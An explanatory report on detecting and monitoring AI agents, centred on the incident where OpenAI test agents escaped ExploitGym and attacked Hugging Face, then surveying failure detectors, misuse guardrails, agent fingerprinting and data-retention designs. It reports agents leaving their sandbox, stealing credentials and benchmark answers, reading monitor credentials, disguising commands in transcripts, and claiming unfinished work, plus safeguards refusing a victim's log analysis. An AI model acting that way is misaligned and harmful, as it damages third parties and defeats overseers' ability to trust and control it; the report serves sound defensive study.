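Some records may have been inaccurate. METR found that agents had tried to disguise their actions by making a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such attempts, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. A provider that monitors agents should still prefer records that the agent can't write to, such as network logs, and investigate when those records differ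 from the transcript.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", probably on 13 July or later, when the attack was ending or already over. A language model had been sorting the company's security alerts, and several related alerts together revealed the intrusion. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that this did not always happen before.

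The attack was noisy. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down by day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through groups of servers |
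| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and removing traces |

The count includes the two days of preparation before the break-in, some of which happened on other companies' systems, so Hugging Face could not have observed all of it at the time.

Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. A person who keeps failing eventually gives up, but these agents could make another attempt almost immediately. The share of requests that fail may therefore be a useful signal for the service receiving them, especially if it combines failures across all the accounts and machines involved. Ordinary agents also make many mistakes, so the service needs to know their normal failure rate.

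The agents left other traces that a receiving service could look for. They used the access tokens of several unrelated Hugging Face users, and servers they controlled fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. Either pattern is unusual when seen across many accounts or machines, though Hugging Face did not say in its announcement which alerts exposed the attack.

Hugging Face could work out what the attacker had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it didn't know who the attacker was or which model the agents were running on, so it treated the incident as a crime and reported it to law enforcement. As with the entries for the copied repository in the first section, it could not tell from the log whether the cause was a mistake, misuse or an out-of-scope action.

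The choice of files suggested an unusual motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently related to ExploitGym and CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. A criminal looking for something to sell would probably have taken more, while an agent trying to pass a test has a reason to want exactly those files. This evidence could not have identified OpenAI, however, because it fits any laboratory that uses these benchmarks.

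Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack log with other companies' commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. A detector that checks only content can misclassify a victim's analysis of an attack as an attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

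Other receiving services had less chance of noticing the agents' activity because it stayed within one customer's account or program. The agents stored files in somebody's account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and they took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI does not report that either company raised the alarm.

### Why Hugging Face spoke first

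OpenAI had earlier warnings and more complete records, but Hugging Face told the public first. One reason is that the agents' assigned task was to attack software, so a detector for attack commands would have flagged almost every ExploitGym session, including those in which nothing was wrong. OpenAI needed to know which computers the agents were attacking. At Hugging Face, there was hardly any innocent explanation for the same commands.

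OpenAI had the records it needed, but they were also spread across the company, and nobody had put them together. One team had seen the message board in May, and on-call staff came across it again in June. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed or why it mattered.

Hugging Face could warn its users without knowing who was responsible. It advised them to replace their access tokens, which might have been compromised, and to check their accounts. If OpenAI's version of events is right, it could not have admitted responsibility on 16 July because it had not yet connected itself to the incident. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

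Credentials linked the two incidents. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored at Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Two had already been replaced in response to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

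Any of these details could have connected the incidents earlier. Hugging Face's announcement did not include the network name or the account. If OpenAI had received these details on 16 July, it could have searched its records that day. A good reason not to publish them is that a computer used in an attack often belongs to another victim. Hugging Face could have sent them privately to whoever ran the computer, but it is unclear when Hugging Face found the name or whether it recognised the owner.

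Making the connection four days earlier would have given OpenAI a reason to stop ExploitGym before 19 July. OpenAI stopped the test only after the alert that day, when agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems. The extra time might therefore have made a large difference to OpenAI, though it would have made little to Hugging Face, since the attack was already over.

The events of 19 July also show how little time staff have after an alert. The alert came at 12:03 (UTC). At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had produced the alert. OpenAI began to stop the test at 17:37. Under its new rule for the most serious alerts about agents' reasoning, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had followed this rule on 19 July,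 the agents would probably not have reached the secrets.

These agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers, so the incident does not show how often a customer's agent would do the same. OpenAI later found that its usual instructions and software for coding agents reduced this kind of behaviour by a factor of more than 100 in early experiments. The report does not give the remaining rate, which a provider would need to estimate how many cases to expect among millions of sessions.

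### How far published cases can be trusted

Threat reports include only misuse that somebody detected, and they leave out most everyday misuse. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and warns that they are not typical. The reported cases can show that a signal occurs in real attacks, but not how often it occurs or how many innocent accounts share it.

The same problem affects claims that something did not happen. Anthropic reports that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that it found no malicious cyber activity on them. The models' safeguards may have worked, but fewer attackers may have had access to these models, or those who did may have avoided detection.

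Anthropic's attributions are difficult for outsiders to check. It ties GTG-20006 to Russia partly because the group's methods and targets resemble those in earlier public reports. That is reasonable evidence, but a skilled imitator could produce the same resemblance. In the distillation cases, Anthropic is accusing its competitors and has a commercial interest in being believed. Outsiders would need the account records to judge the accusation, and Anthropic can't publish them without exposing its methods and its customers' data.

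The Hugging Face incident is much better documented. Two companies with separate logs found the same credentials and the same storage account, and the company responsible admitted its part. METR also reviewed the incident as an outside party, but it depended on OpenAI for its evidence. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the team used AI agents for much of the reading, and METR says those agents were often unreliable.

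OpenAI could remove unpublished information from METR's report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. It also acknowledges that its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of the wording. METR took no payment for the work, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

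The investigators did not fully agree on the agents' motive, even though they could read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to understand how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was secondary. An analyst who has only a receiving service's logs should be even more cautious about inferring motives.

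Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Systematic tracking would help with selective publication by companies, but it would still miss incidents that nobody noticed.

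These investigations don't measure the *miss rate*, the share of cases that a provider fails to detect. Investigators can't calculate it from the cases they found. Capture–recapture could estimate it if victims and security companies kept their own list of attacks carried out with Claude, and Anthropic checked how many of those it had found independently.

But outsiders can compile such a list only if they know which model each attacker used, and Hugging Face could not identify the model even from a log of more than 17,000 events. Researchers running a controlled test don't have this problem because they plant the cases themselves and know how many there are.

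## Controlled tests of failure detectors, misuse detectors and agent identification

Controlled tests can measure a detector's misses as well as its false positives. But researchers choose how often failures and attacks occur in these tests, and usually make them far more common than in real traffic.

### Telling failed runs from successful ones

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested several detectors on τ-bench. In this benchmark, an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop while another language model plays the customer. Each run is scored by the final state of the database, so an agent can't pass just by sounding helpful. The study covers *silent failures*, in which the agent misses its goal without an error or a crash. In the most common silent failure, the agent gave up and passed the customer to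 a human.

The main test had 660 runs, of which 596 failed. Each detector scores every run by how suspicious it looks. The study compares detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
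| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated cycles of actions | 0.67 |
| How much the text differs from that of successful runs | 0.55 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.43 |
| The agent's internal state | 0.79 |

Counting steps requires no model, yet it beat every detector in the table except the one that reads the agent's internal state. But failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones (an AUROC of 0.74 for transcript length), while failed shop runs tended to be slightly shorter (0.46). A provider that uses length as a signal therefore needs a separate normal range for each kind of task.

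The language model that judged the runs called 99% of them failures, and 90% did fail, so a simple count would make it look accurate. But when the researchers ranked the runs by the model's confidence in its verdict, the ranking was no better than chance. They tried only one judge with one prompt, but they cite a study of a newer version of τ-bench in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies scored above 0.65. Providers often use models to judge transcripts, as Anthropic did in its study of Claude Code, so they should check these judgements against outcomes where they can.

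The best detector learns what successful runs look like and needs no examples of failure:

1. It collects runs that are known to have succeeded. A provider might know this from what happened afterwards, for example if nobody reversed the booking.
2. Just before each action, it records the numbers inside the neural network (its *activations*), and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each one.
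3. For each step of a new run, it measures how far the activations h are from normal: z = √(average of [(h − μ)/σ]²). If every number is two standard deviations from its mean, z is 2.
4. It scores the run by its most unusual step, and flags the run if the score exceeds a threshold that 10% of successful runs also exceed.

Only a company that runs the model can read its activations, so a code host or a bank could not use this method.

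Part of the detector's success comes from run length. After the researchers removed the effect of length, its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.68. On 73 failures in which no tool had returned an error, it scored 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.72). Providers most need help with failures like these, because they leave the fewest other traces.

A detector's score can also depend on details of the test. The text-comparison detector scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when an openly available model did, while the internal-state detector's score barely changed (0.78 and 0.81). On arithmetic problems that agents worked on with a calculator, a silent failure meant a confident wrong answer. There, the internal-state detector scored higher than the text detector for one model (0.73 to 0.58) and slightly lower for another (0.63 to 0.67).

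The detector's baseline for a normal run does not transfer from one agent to another, so a model provider would have to rebuild it after each major update, when new failures are most likely. Rebuilding it may not take long, because the detector still worked when the researchers built it from only five successful runs. A bigger uncertainty is whether it would work as well on more capable agents, which may fail in ways that look less like giving up. The main test used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which succeeded in only about 10% of its runs.

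### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A provider that knows a run failed will also want to know which step caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif compared methods for finding this step, including an internal-state method, with a rule that always names the last step. In three sets of τ-bench runs, the rule was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases, while the internal-state method was right in 31%, 53% and 12%.

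The last-step rule does well because of how the researchers labelled the runs. If an agent stops before finishing, no step caused the failure, so by convention they labelled the point where it gave up, which is near the end. To find steps that did ruin a run, they replayed each run and checked after every step whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. Only 66 of the 596 failures contained a step that put the goal out of reach, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

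Other benchmarks have similar problems. Who&When is a collection of failed runs, each labelled with its decisive mistake. On one part of it, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time, while published methods range from 13%, which is worse than that fixed rule, to 52%. In TRAIL, another benchmark, 81% of the runs contain more than one labelled error, so singling out one of them is partly arbitrary.

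If a provider groups failures by cause, as Microsoft did with crashes, a method that mostly picks the last step may put thousands of unrelated failures into one group called "handed over to a human".

### Confidence and consistency as warnings

Detectors like these judge a run from the outside, but a provider could also ask the agent how confident it is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define three ways to measure whether the answer is useful:

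- *Calibration* compares stated confidence with results. An agent that claims 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time.
- *Discrimination* is the probability that the agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed.
- The *Brier score* covers both. It takes the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averages it over all tasks and subtracts the result from 1.

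A provider that wants to use an agent's stated confidence as a signal should first check its discrimination, meaning whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail. An agent that states 70% confidence before every task and succeeds in 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help predict which tasks will fail. Its Brier score would still seem good, at 0.79 when inverted so that higher is better.

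Another possible warning sign is that an agent gets different results when it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Eight successes in ten attempts give 0.36. Ten failures in ten give the maximum score of 1, so a high score doesn't show that the agent is succeeding. A provider also can't rerun a customer's session to measure consistency, because the agent might buy a second ticket or change the same file again. It could compare similar tasks from many customers, but differences between the tasks would look like inconsistency.

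Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They conclude that consistency and predictability (which includes confidence) most need research. An agent's own confidence is therefore a doubtful signal for now, particularly since many of the complaints on Reddit were about agents that claimed to have done work they had not done.

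### Checking messages for misuse

Misuse detectors usually have to decide before the agent acts. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Uber in which a language model approves or blocks every message an agent receives and every reply it sends. To test it, they built PAGE, a benchmark of about 2,000 messages for four imaginary agents that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. Some messages are attacks, such as a request to send money to an unauthorised account. Others are harmless but outside the agent's job, such as a restaurant booking sent to the banking agent.

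They gave the checking model different instructions and compared the results:

| Instructions | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Wrongly approved, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 25.0% |
| List of forbidden requests | 87.2% | 14.5% | 49.0% |
| List of permitted requests | At least 96.8% | 83.3% | 9.9% |
| The same list after one revision | At least 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.7% |

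The list of permitted requests works best because nobody can list everything an agent should refuse. The revised version wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages, and adding the list of forbidden requests raised this to 8.2%. A company that builds a customer-service agent can write a list of permitted requests, but a model provider whose customers use the same model for thousands of purposes would need a separate list for each purpose.

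These results may be somewhat optimistic. Templates and another language model produced most of the messages, and real attackers are more inventive. The researchers also revised the list after studying its mistakes, although they report a check on held-out messages.

### Looking across several requests

PAGE scores every message separately, so it can't show whether a detector that also used earlier messages would catch more. For example, someone might ask a travel agent for one customer's itinerary and then for 500 others, one at a time. Each request might be legitimate on its own, and a detector that didn't use the earlier requests would treat the last one the same way as the first.

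Anthropic's investigation of accounts that requested search-engine keywords shows that such patterns occur, but it doesn't report a detection or false-positive rate. To measure the benefit of memory, researchers would need to test detectors with and without memory on the same sessions, including innocent ones that are long and repetitive.

They would also have to compare false positives per user rather than per message. If a detector wrongly blocks 3.6% of legitimate messages and its errors are independent, an innocent user who sends 20 messages has a 52% chance of at least one wrong block. A detector with memory could block only after several suspicious messages, as the three-flag threshold does for accounts, but it would let the first few through.

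### Why a block rate is not an error rate

A provider always knows what share of messages its detector blocks, but it can't tell from that share how many of the decisions are wrong. In PAGE, 43% of the messages should be blocked, and a detector with the error rates of the revised list would block about 43% of all messages. In live traffic where only 1% should be blocked, the same detector, with the same error rates, would block about 4.5%.

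Approval rates are just as hard to interpret without knowing which messages were legitimate and which were attacks. When Pal and colleagues chose a model for their detector, the smallest candidate approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate messages. The model they chose approved 99% to 100% of them, but it also approved 15% of a general set of attacks, compared with 7% for a slower model.

People have to review individual decisions to find the error rates in live traffic, including approvals, because reviewing only the blocked messages would miss every wrong approval.

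### Running a trial policy silently

A provider can collect useful cases for review by running a new policy without enforcing it. Persona Guardrail starts in what Pal and colleagues call *shadow mode*, where it observes real traffic but blocks nothing. They add to the permitted list any legitimate requests that the first version did not cover.

The same idea works for replacing an existing policy. Suppose that a provider runs a trial policy silently beside the live one on 100,000 messages:

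| | Trial policy would approve | Trial policy would block |
|---|---|---|
| Live policy approves | 95,500 | 1,500 |
| Live policy blocks | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Of 100,000 messages, the live policy blocks 3% and the trial policy would block 3.5%, but the two disagree on 2,500. The trial policy would block 1,500 messages that the live policy allows, and allow 1,000 that it blocks. If reviewers find that 300 of the new blocks are justified and 900 of the newly allowed messages are harmless, the trial policy would make 300 more wrong blocks (1,200 added minus 900 removed) and 200 fewer wrong approvals (300 removed minus 100 added). The provider can decide whether that is worthwhile by reviewing only the 2,500 messages on which the policies disagree.

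Reviewing disagreements can't reveal mistakes that both policies make, so reviewers should also sample messages on which the policies agree. If the live policy blocks an agent's message, the session stops or changes course, and the provider never finds out what the agent would have done next. A silent trial also doesn't show how people will change their behaviour once the policy applies to them.

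### Recognising an agent from its visit

A receiving service often has to start with a more basic question, which is whether a visitor is a person or an agent. Three studies from May and June 2026 had agents visit specially built websites, and then trained a classifier to name the visitor from its *fingerprint*, a combination of traits that can include:

- **Network traits:** These include the visitor's network address and the list of encryption methods that its software offers when it connects.
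- **Browser traits:** The software describes itself in each request, and a script on the page can read details such as screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores.
- **Behaviour:** The page can record the time between keystrokes, how the visitor scrolls and how the pointer moves.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) had seven agents book a flight, shop and post in a forum, with 1,000 runs per agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used pages with small puzzles, such as a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) also included simpler web scrapers and did not use behaviour.

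| | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 7 | 6 | 6, plus 6 simpler tools |
| Data from agents and tools | 1,000 runs each | 30 runs each | Most of 1,383 visits |
| People for comparison | 56 students on their own computers | 30 participants on a researcher's laptop | The researchers on two Linux computers |
| Network traits alone | Not tested | 77% (encryption) | 81% |
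| Browser traits alone | 0.82 | 82% (request headers) | 93% |
| Behaviour alone | 0.999 | 100% | Not tested |
| Everything tested together | 1.00 | 100% | 99.3% |

The percentages measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues instead report F1, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of each visitor's sessions that the classifier finds.

Behaviour was the most distinctive signal in the study by Wang and colleagues. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each target, while people's pointers moved continuously. Several agents filled in text all at once, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keystrokes.

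Network traits alone were less reliable. Kang and colleagues could hardly tell the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents apart by their connections, and their classifier never correctly identified Gemini from network or header traits alone. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents running on a user's own computer have much the same network traits as the user, whereas agents in the cloud are easier to recognise.

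The classifiers may have partly learned to recognise particular computers. All the people in the study by Kang and colleagues used the same laptop, so a classifier could have used traits of that laptop to identify human visitors. When the researchers removed traits that might reveal the source, the F1 score for recognising people by their encryption settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Fayolle and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running their local agents on the same computers as the human visits, and browser traits still distinguished those agents from people.

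### New tasks, new agents and updates

Wang and colleagues also trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. With behaviour alone, F1 fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser traits added, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, perhaps partly because the same few computers appeared in training and testing. If a service's pages differ from the test site, accuracy will probably be lower until the service trains the classifier on data from its own visitors.

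None of the three studies measured accuracy on agents missing from the training data. Their classifiers can only choose from a fixed list, so they would label a new agent as a known agent or a person. Wang and colleagues think the difference between people and agents may hold for some new agents, since the behaviours were so distinct, but they did not test this.

There is also little evidence about what happens after an update. During the study by Wang and colleagues, the browser traits of most commercial agents stayed fairly stable, but those of ChatGPT Agent changed. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions. One of their most consistent network traits probably depends on the type of processor, so moving an agent to a machine with a different processor type could change its fingerprint.

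A receiving service also has to identify the visitor quickly. Kang and colleagues reached an F1 above 0.6 after three requests. Wang and colleagues' combined classifier needed about a minute to reach its best accuracy, while most agents finished their tasks within three minutes. Detection at this speed can stop a long visit but is often too slow to prevent a single purchase.

Common defences may recognise fewer agents than these classifiers do. When Wang and colleagues turned on the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, only Manus, one of the seven agents, was unable to complete the tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a known bot, so the block probably worked because the agent identified itself.

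### Whose agent it is

The classifiers identify which agent product is visiting, but not the principal using it. Thousands of people can use the same cloud agent with the same screen size and typing pattern, so a website that linked accounts by this fingerprint would combine the records of unrelated customers. One principal could also use several agents and appear as several kinds of visitor.

A fingerprint can still help with account linking if the service first works out how common it is. Suppose 50 accounts share a network address and a combination of browser traits. The match is strong evidence of a connection if only one in 100,000 visitors has that combination, but weak evidence if every customer of a popular agent has it. A large service can use its pooled records to check how common the combination is.

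### Laboratory accuracy at realistic base rates

As with the invented misuse detector earlier, the share of a failure detector's flags that are correct in ordinary traffic depends heavily on how often runs fail. Naagarajan and Streif calculated that if a detector flags 10% of successful runs, about 25% of its flags are correct when 5% of runs fail, and about 6% when 1% fail. These figures imply that the detector catches roughly 63% of failures.

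Ordinary failures are more common than that. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, 8–9% of sessions with more skilled users and 23% of those with novices did not achieve even partial success. If the detector performed equally well on these sessions, about 37% of its flags would be right for the more skilled users and 65% for novices, which could be good enough to choose sessions for review.

Misuse is rarer. Persona Guardrail's revised list made few errors on PAGE, but if only 1% of messages should be blocked, only about 21% of its blocks would be correct. These blocks affect users immediately, so a wrong one does more harm than an unnecessary review.

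The tests of agent identification included too few people to measure a low false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues tested their combined classifier on about 109 human sessions, and it made no mistakes. By the same statistics that apply to rare failures, this result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.7%, even if all the sessions were independent. Suppose that agents make up 1% of a website's visitors and the classifier finds them all. At a false-positive rate of 2.7%, only about 27% of the visitors it flags would be agents. The 30 sessions in the study by Kang and colleagues are compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 10%.

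Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their detector to rank runs for human review. A company could also use it to hide failures by dropping the flagged runs, so they suggest keeping the alerts in the audit trail.

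## Confidentiality limits on pooling records

A detector needs records, but many companies do not let a model provider keep any. Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses often want zero data retention. Under that arrangement, the provider's software may check each request for misuse as it arrives but must then discard it.

Some misuse is visible only across several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student or a network administrator. Counting flags per account would not help, because each conversation might raise none. To detect the pattern, someone has to keep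 the first conversation until the second takes place.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave different answers to this problem in the summer of 2026, but by November their answers had become quite similar.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, companies could no longer use Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under zero data retention. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic stores prompts and outputs for 30 days, then automatically deletes them unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The terms for older models did not change.

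One attack that Anthropic wanted to catch is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95% of the time. Software that checks each request separately may refuse nearly all of them without detecting that they are related, but the pattern is obvious when the prompts are stored together.

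By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled route, for example after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Eligible customers could also supply their own encryption key. As Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains, the key stays in the customer's cloud account. The cloud provider's audit log shows the customer every operation Anthropic performs with the key, but Anthropic's software can still read the data.

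Even so, many customers could not accept the rule. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that has another supplier store its data must notify all its clients and update its contracts. Many customers also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) concludes that customers objected to who would do the review, not to the review itself.

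In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. It also predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

Help Net Security points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but never explained why this should be 30 days. Two of the break-ins in Anthropic's later threat report took about three hours and 34 hours, so a week would have covered both. But a patient attacker can spread an attack over more than 30 days. If a detector needs three related requests to recognise an attack, someone who sends one every 16 days never has more than two in the same 30-day window, and completes six steps in 80 days.

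### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI took the opposite position on 19 August. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across interactions while keeping zero data retention. It works as follows:

1. The customer keeps prompts and responses on infrastructure that it controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the encrypted content and the customer controls the keys.
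2. OpenAI's software analyses related interactions together.
3. If the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides on this basis whether to act against the account. The customer can check the alert against its own records, and can share them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

Under this design, the customer keeps a good deal of content and OpenAI keeps none. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), arguing that a system must retain some information to recognise behaviour over time, and that zero data retention shifts investigation to the customer.

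When OpenAI previewed the system, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had not described how it would handle false positives, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not public. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and the paper does exist, since by late November OpenAI's API documentation was referring readers to its appendix. OpenAI also began introducing the system in September, but two months later only a small group of companies had access, and there was no date for a wider launch.

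The same documentation shows that a customer cannot count on zero data retention for every model. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from specific customers for specific models, with written notice in advance. It can then apply either of two other arrangements:

- Under *Private Retention*, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and nobody reads it unless the law requires this.
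- Under *Safety Retention*, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers have flagged and let staff read it. OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

OpenAI can therefore resort to the kind of human review that Anthropic introduced in June, but for selected customers.

Private Retention may also miss some patterns. OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests", but does not give the sample's size. If the sample were a random 1%, the chance that it included both of Houze's conversations would be 1 in 10,000.

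### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced a similar system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, under zero data retention. For these customers, Anthropic did without the stored records it had called essential a few weeks earlier.

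Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers still have to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but can do so in their own cloud accounts and with their own keys. The public beta opened on 23 November. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes. For a fast attack, the time between scans matters more than the 30-day retention period. If scans ran daily, a three-hour break-in would usually be over before the next one began.

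When the software finds a problem, it creates a *Safety Case*. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the case includes the type of harm, its status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security staff review the transcripts and report back to Anthropic.

Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) describes the stored safety records as encrypted files that can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses, in a format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. Staff presumably have to look up the identifiers in other logs, so a customer that keeps no such logs could receive an alert it cannot investigate.

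The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic or a cloud company, depending on the platform | On infrastructure the customer controls | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who controls access | Anthropic or the cloud company, with a customer key as an option | Customer | Customer |
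| What the software analyses | Prompts and outputs from 30 days | Related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the model provider learns | The content, if a reviewer opens it | Category and severity of the alert | That there is an alert, with some metadata |
| Who reviews the content | Approved staff | Customer | Customer |

When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

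Neither company's system covers everything an agent might use. On Anthropic's own platform, the safeguards apply to requests sent through its main interface for messages. Exame reports that they do not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic-hosted agents. OpenAI lists its interface for agents as ineligible for zero data retention. Both systems therefore suit customers who run an agent themselves and call the model at each step.

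### Whose records the software can compare

According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, anyone who sends private data to an AI service should know where the company stores it, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. For monitoring, it also matters whose records the software can compare.

| Design | Within a session | Across one customer's accounts | Across customers |
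|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each request | Partly | No | No |
| 30-day rule | Yes | Yes | Possible where Anthropic holds the records, unclear elsewhere |
| Private Safety Processing | Yes | Probably | Not stated |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

Even a check of a single request can cover much of a session. No data carries over in the model between requests, so under zero data retention the customer's program normally resends the earlier messages with each new one. A check of a late request will then include them, unless the program has shortened the history.

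OpenAI names coordinated accounts as a risk but does not define which interactions count as "related". Anthropic says more explicitly that its system should detect attacks that unfold across many sessions and accounts.

Comparisons across customers are the most doubtful. Each customer's content is in a separate store, so the software would have to transfer information between stores to detect that two customers were attacking the same target. Neither company's announcement describes such a transfer.

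This could matter if, for example, a criminal used keys stolen from 20 customers to attack one hospital, with two suspicious sessions per key. A provider that could group sessions by target would find 40 sessions aimed at the same hospital. Under the new designs, each customer's store would contain only two, which may not be enough to trigger an alert. Even if two sessions did trigger an alert, the provider could not tell that the target was the same from alerts containing only a category and a severity.

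The provider keeps some information about every customer. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from *system data*, which includes account details, usage statistics and billing information. With system data, a provider can link accounts that share a payment card and notice the heavy traffic of a large distillation campaign, but it can't see what the requests were for.

Confidentiality rules limit learning about ordinary failures the most, such as when agents delete the wrong file or give up early. Both systems screen for misuse and for agents that exceed their authority, but neither company describes using them to find out why ordinary failures happen. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic also does not use the data to train classifiers, so these customers' sessions cannot directly improve the detectors that monitor them.

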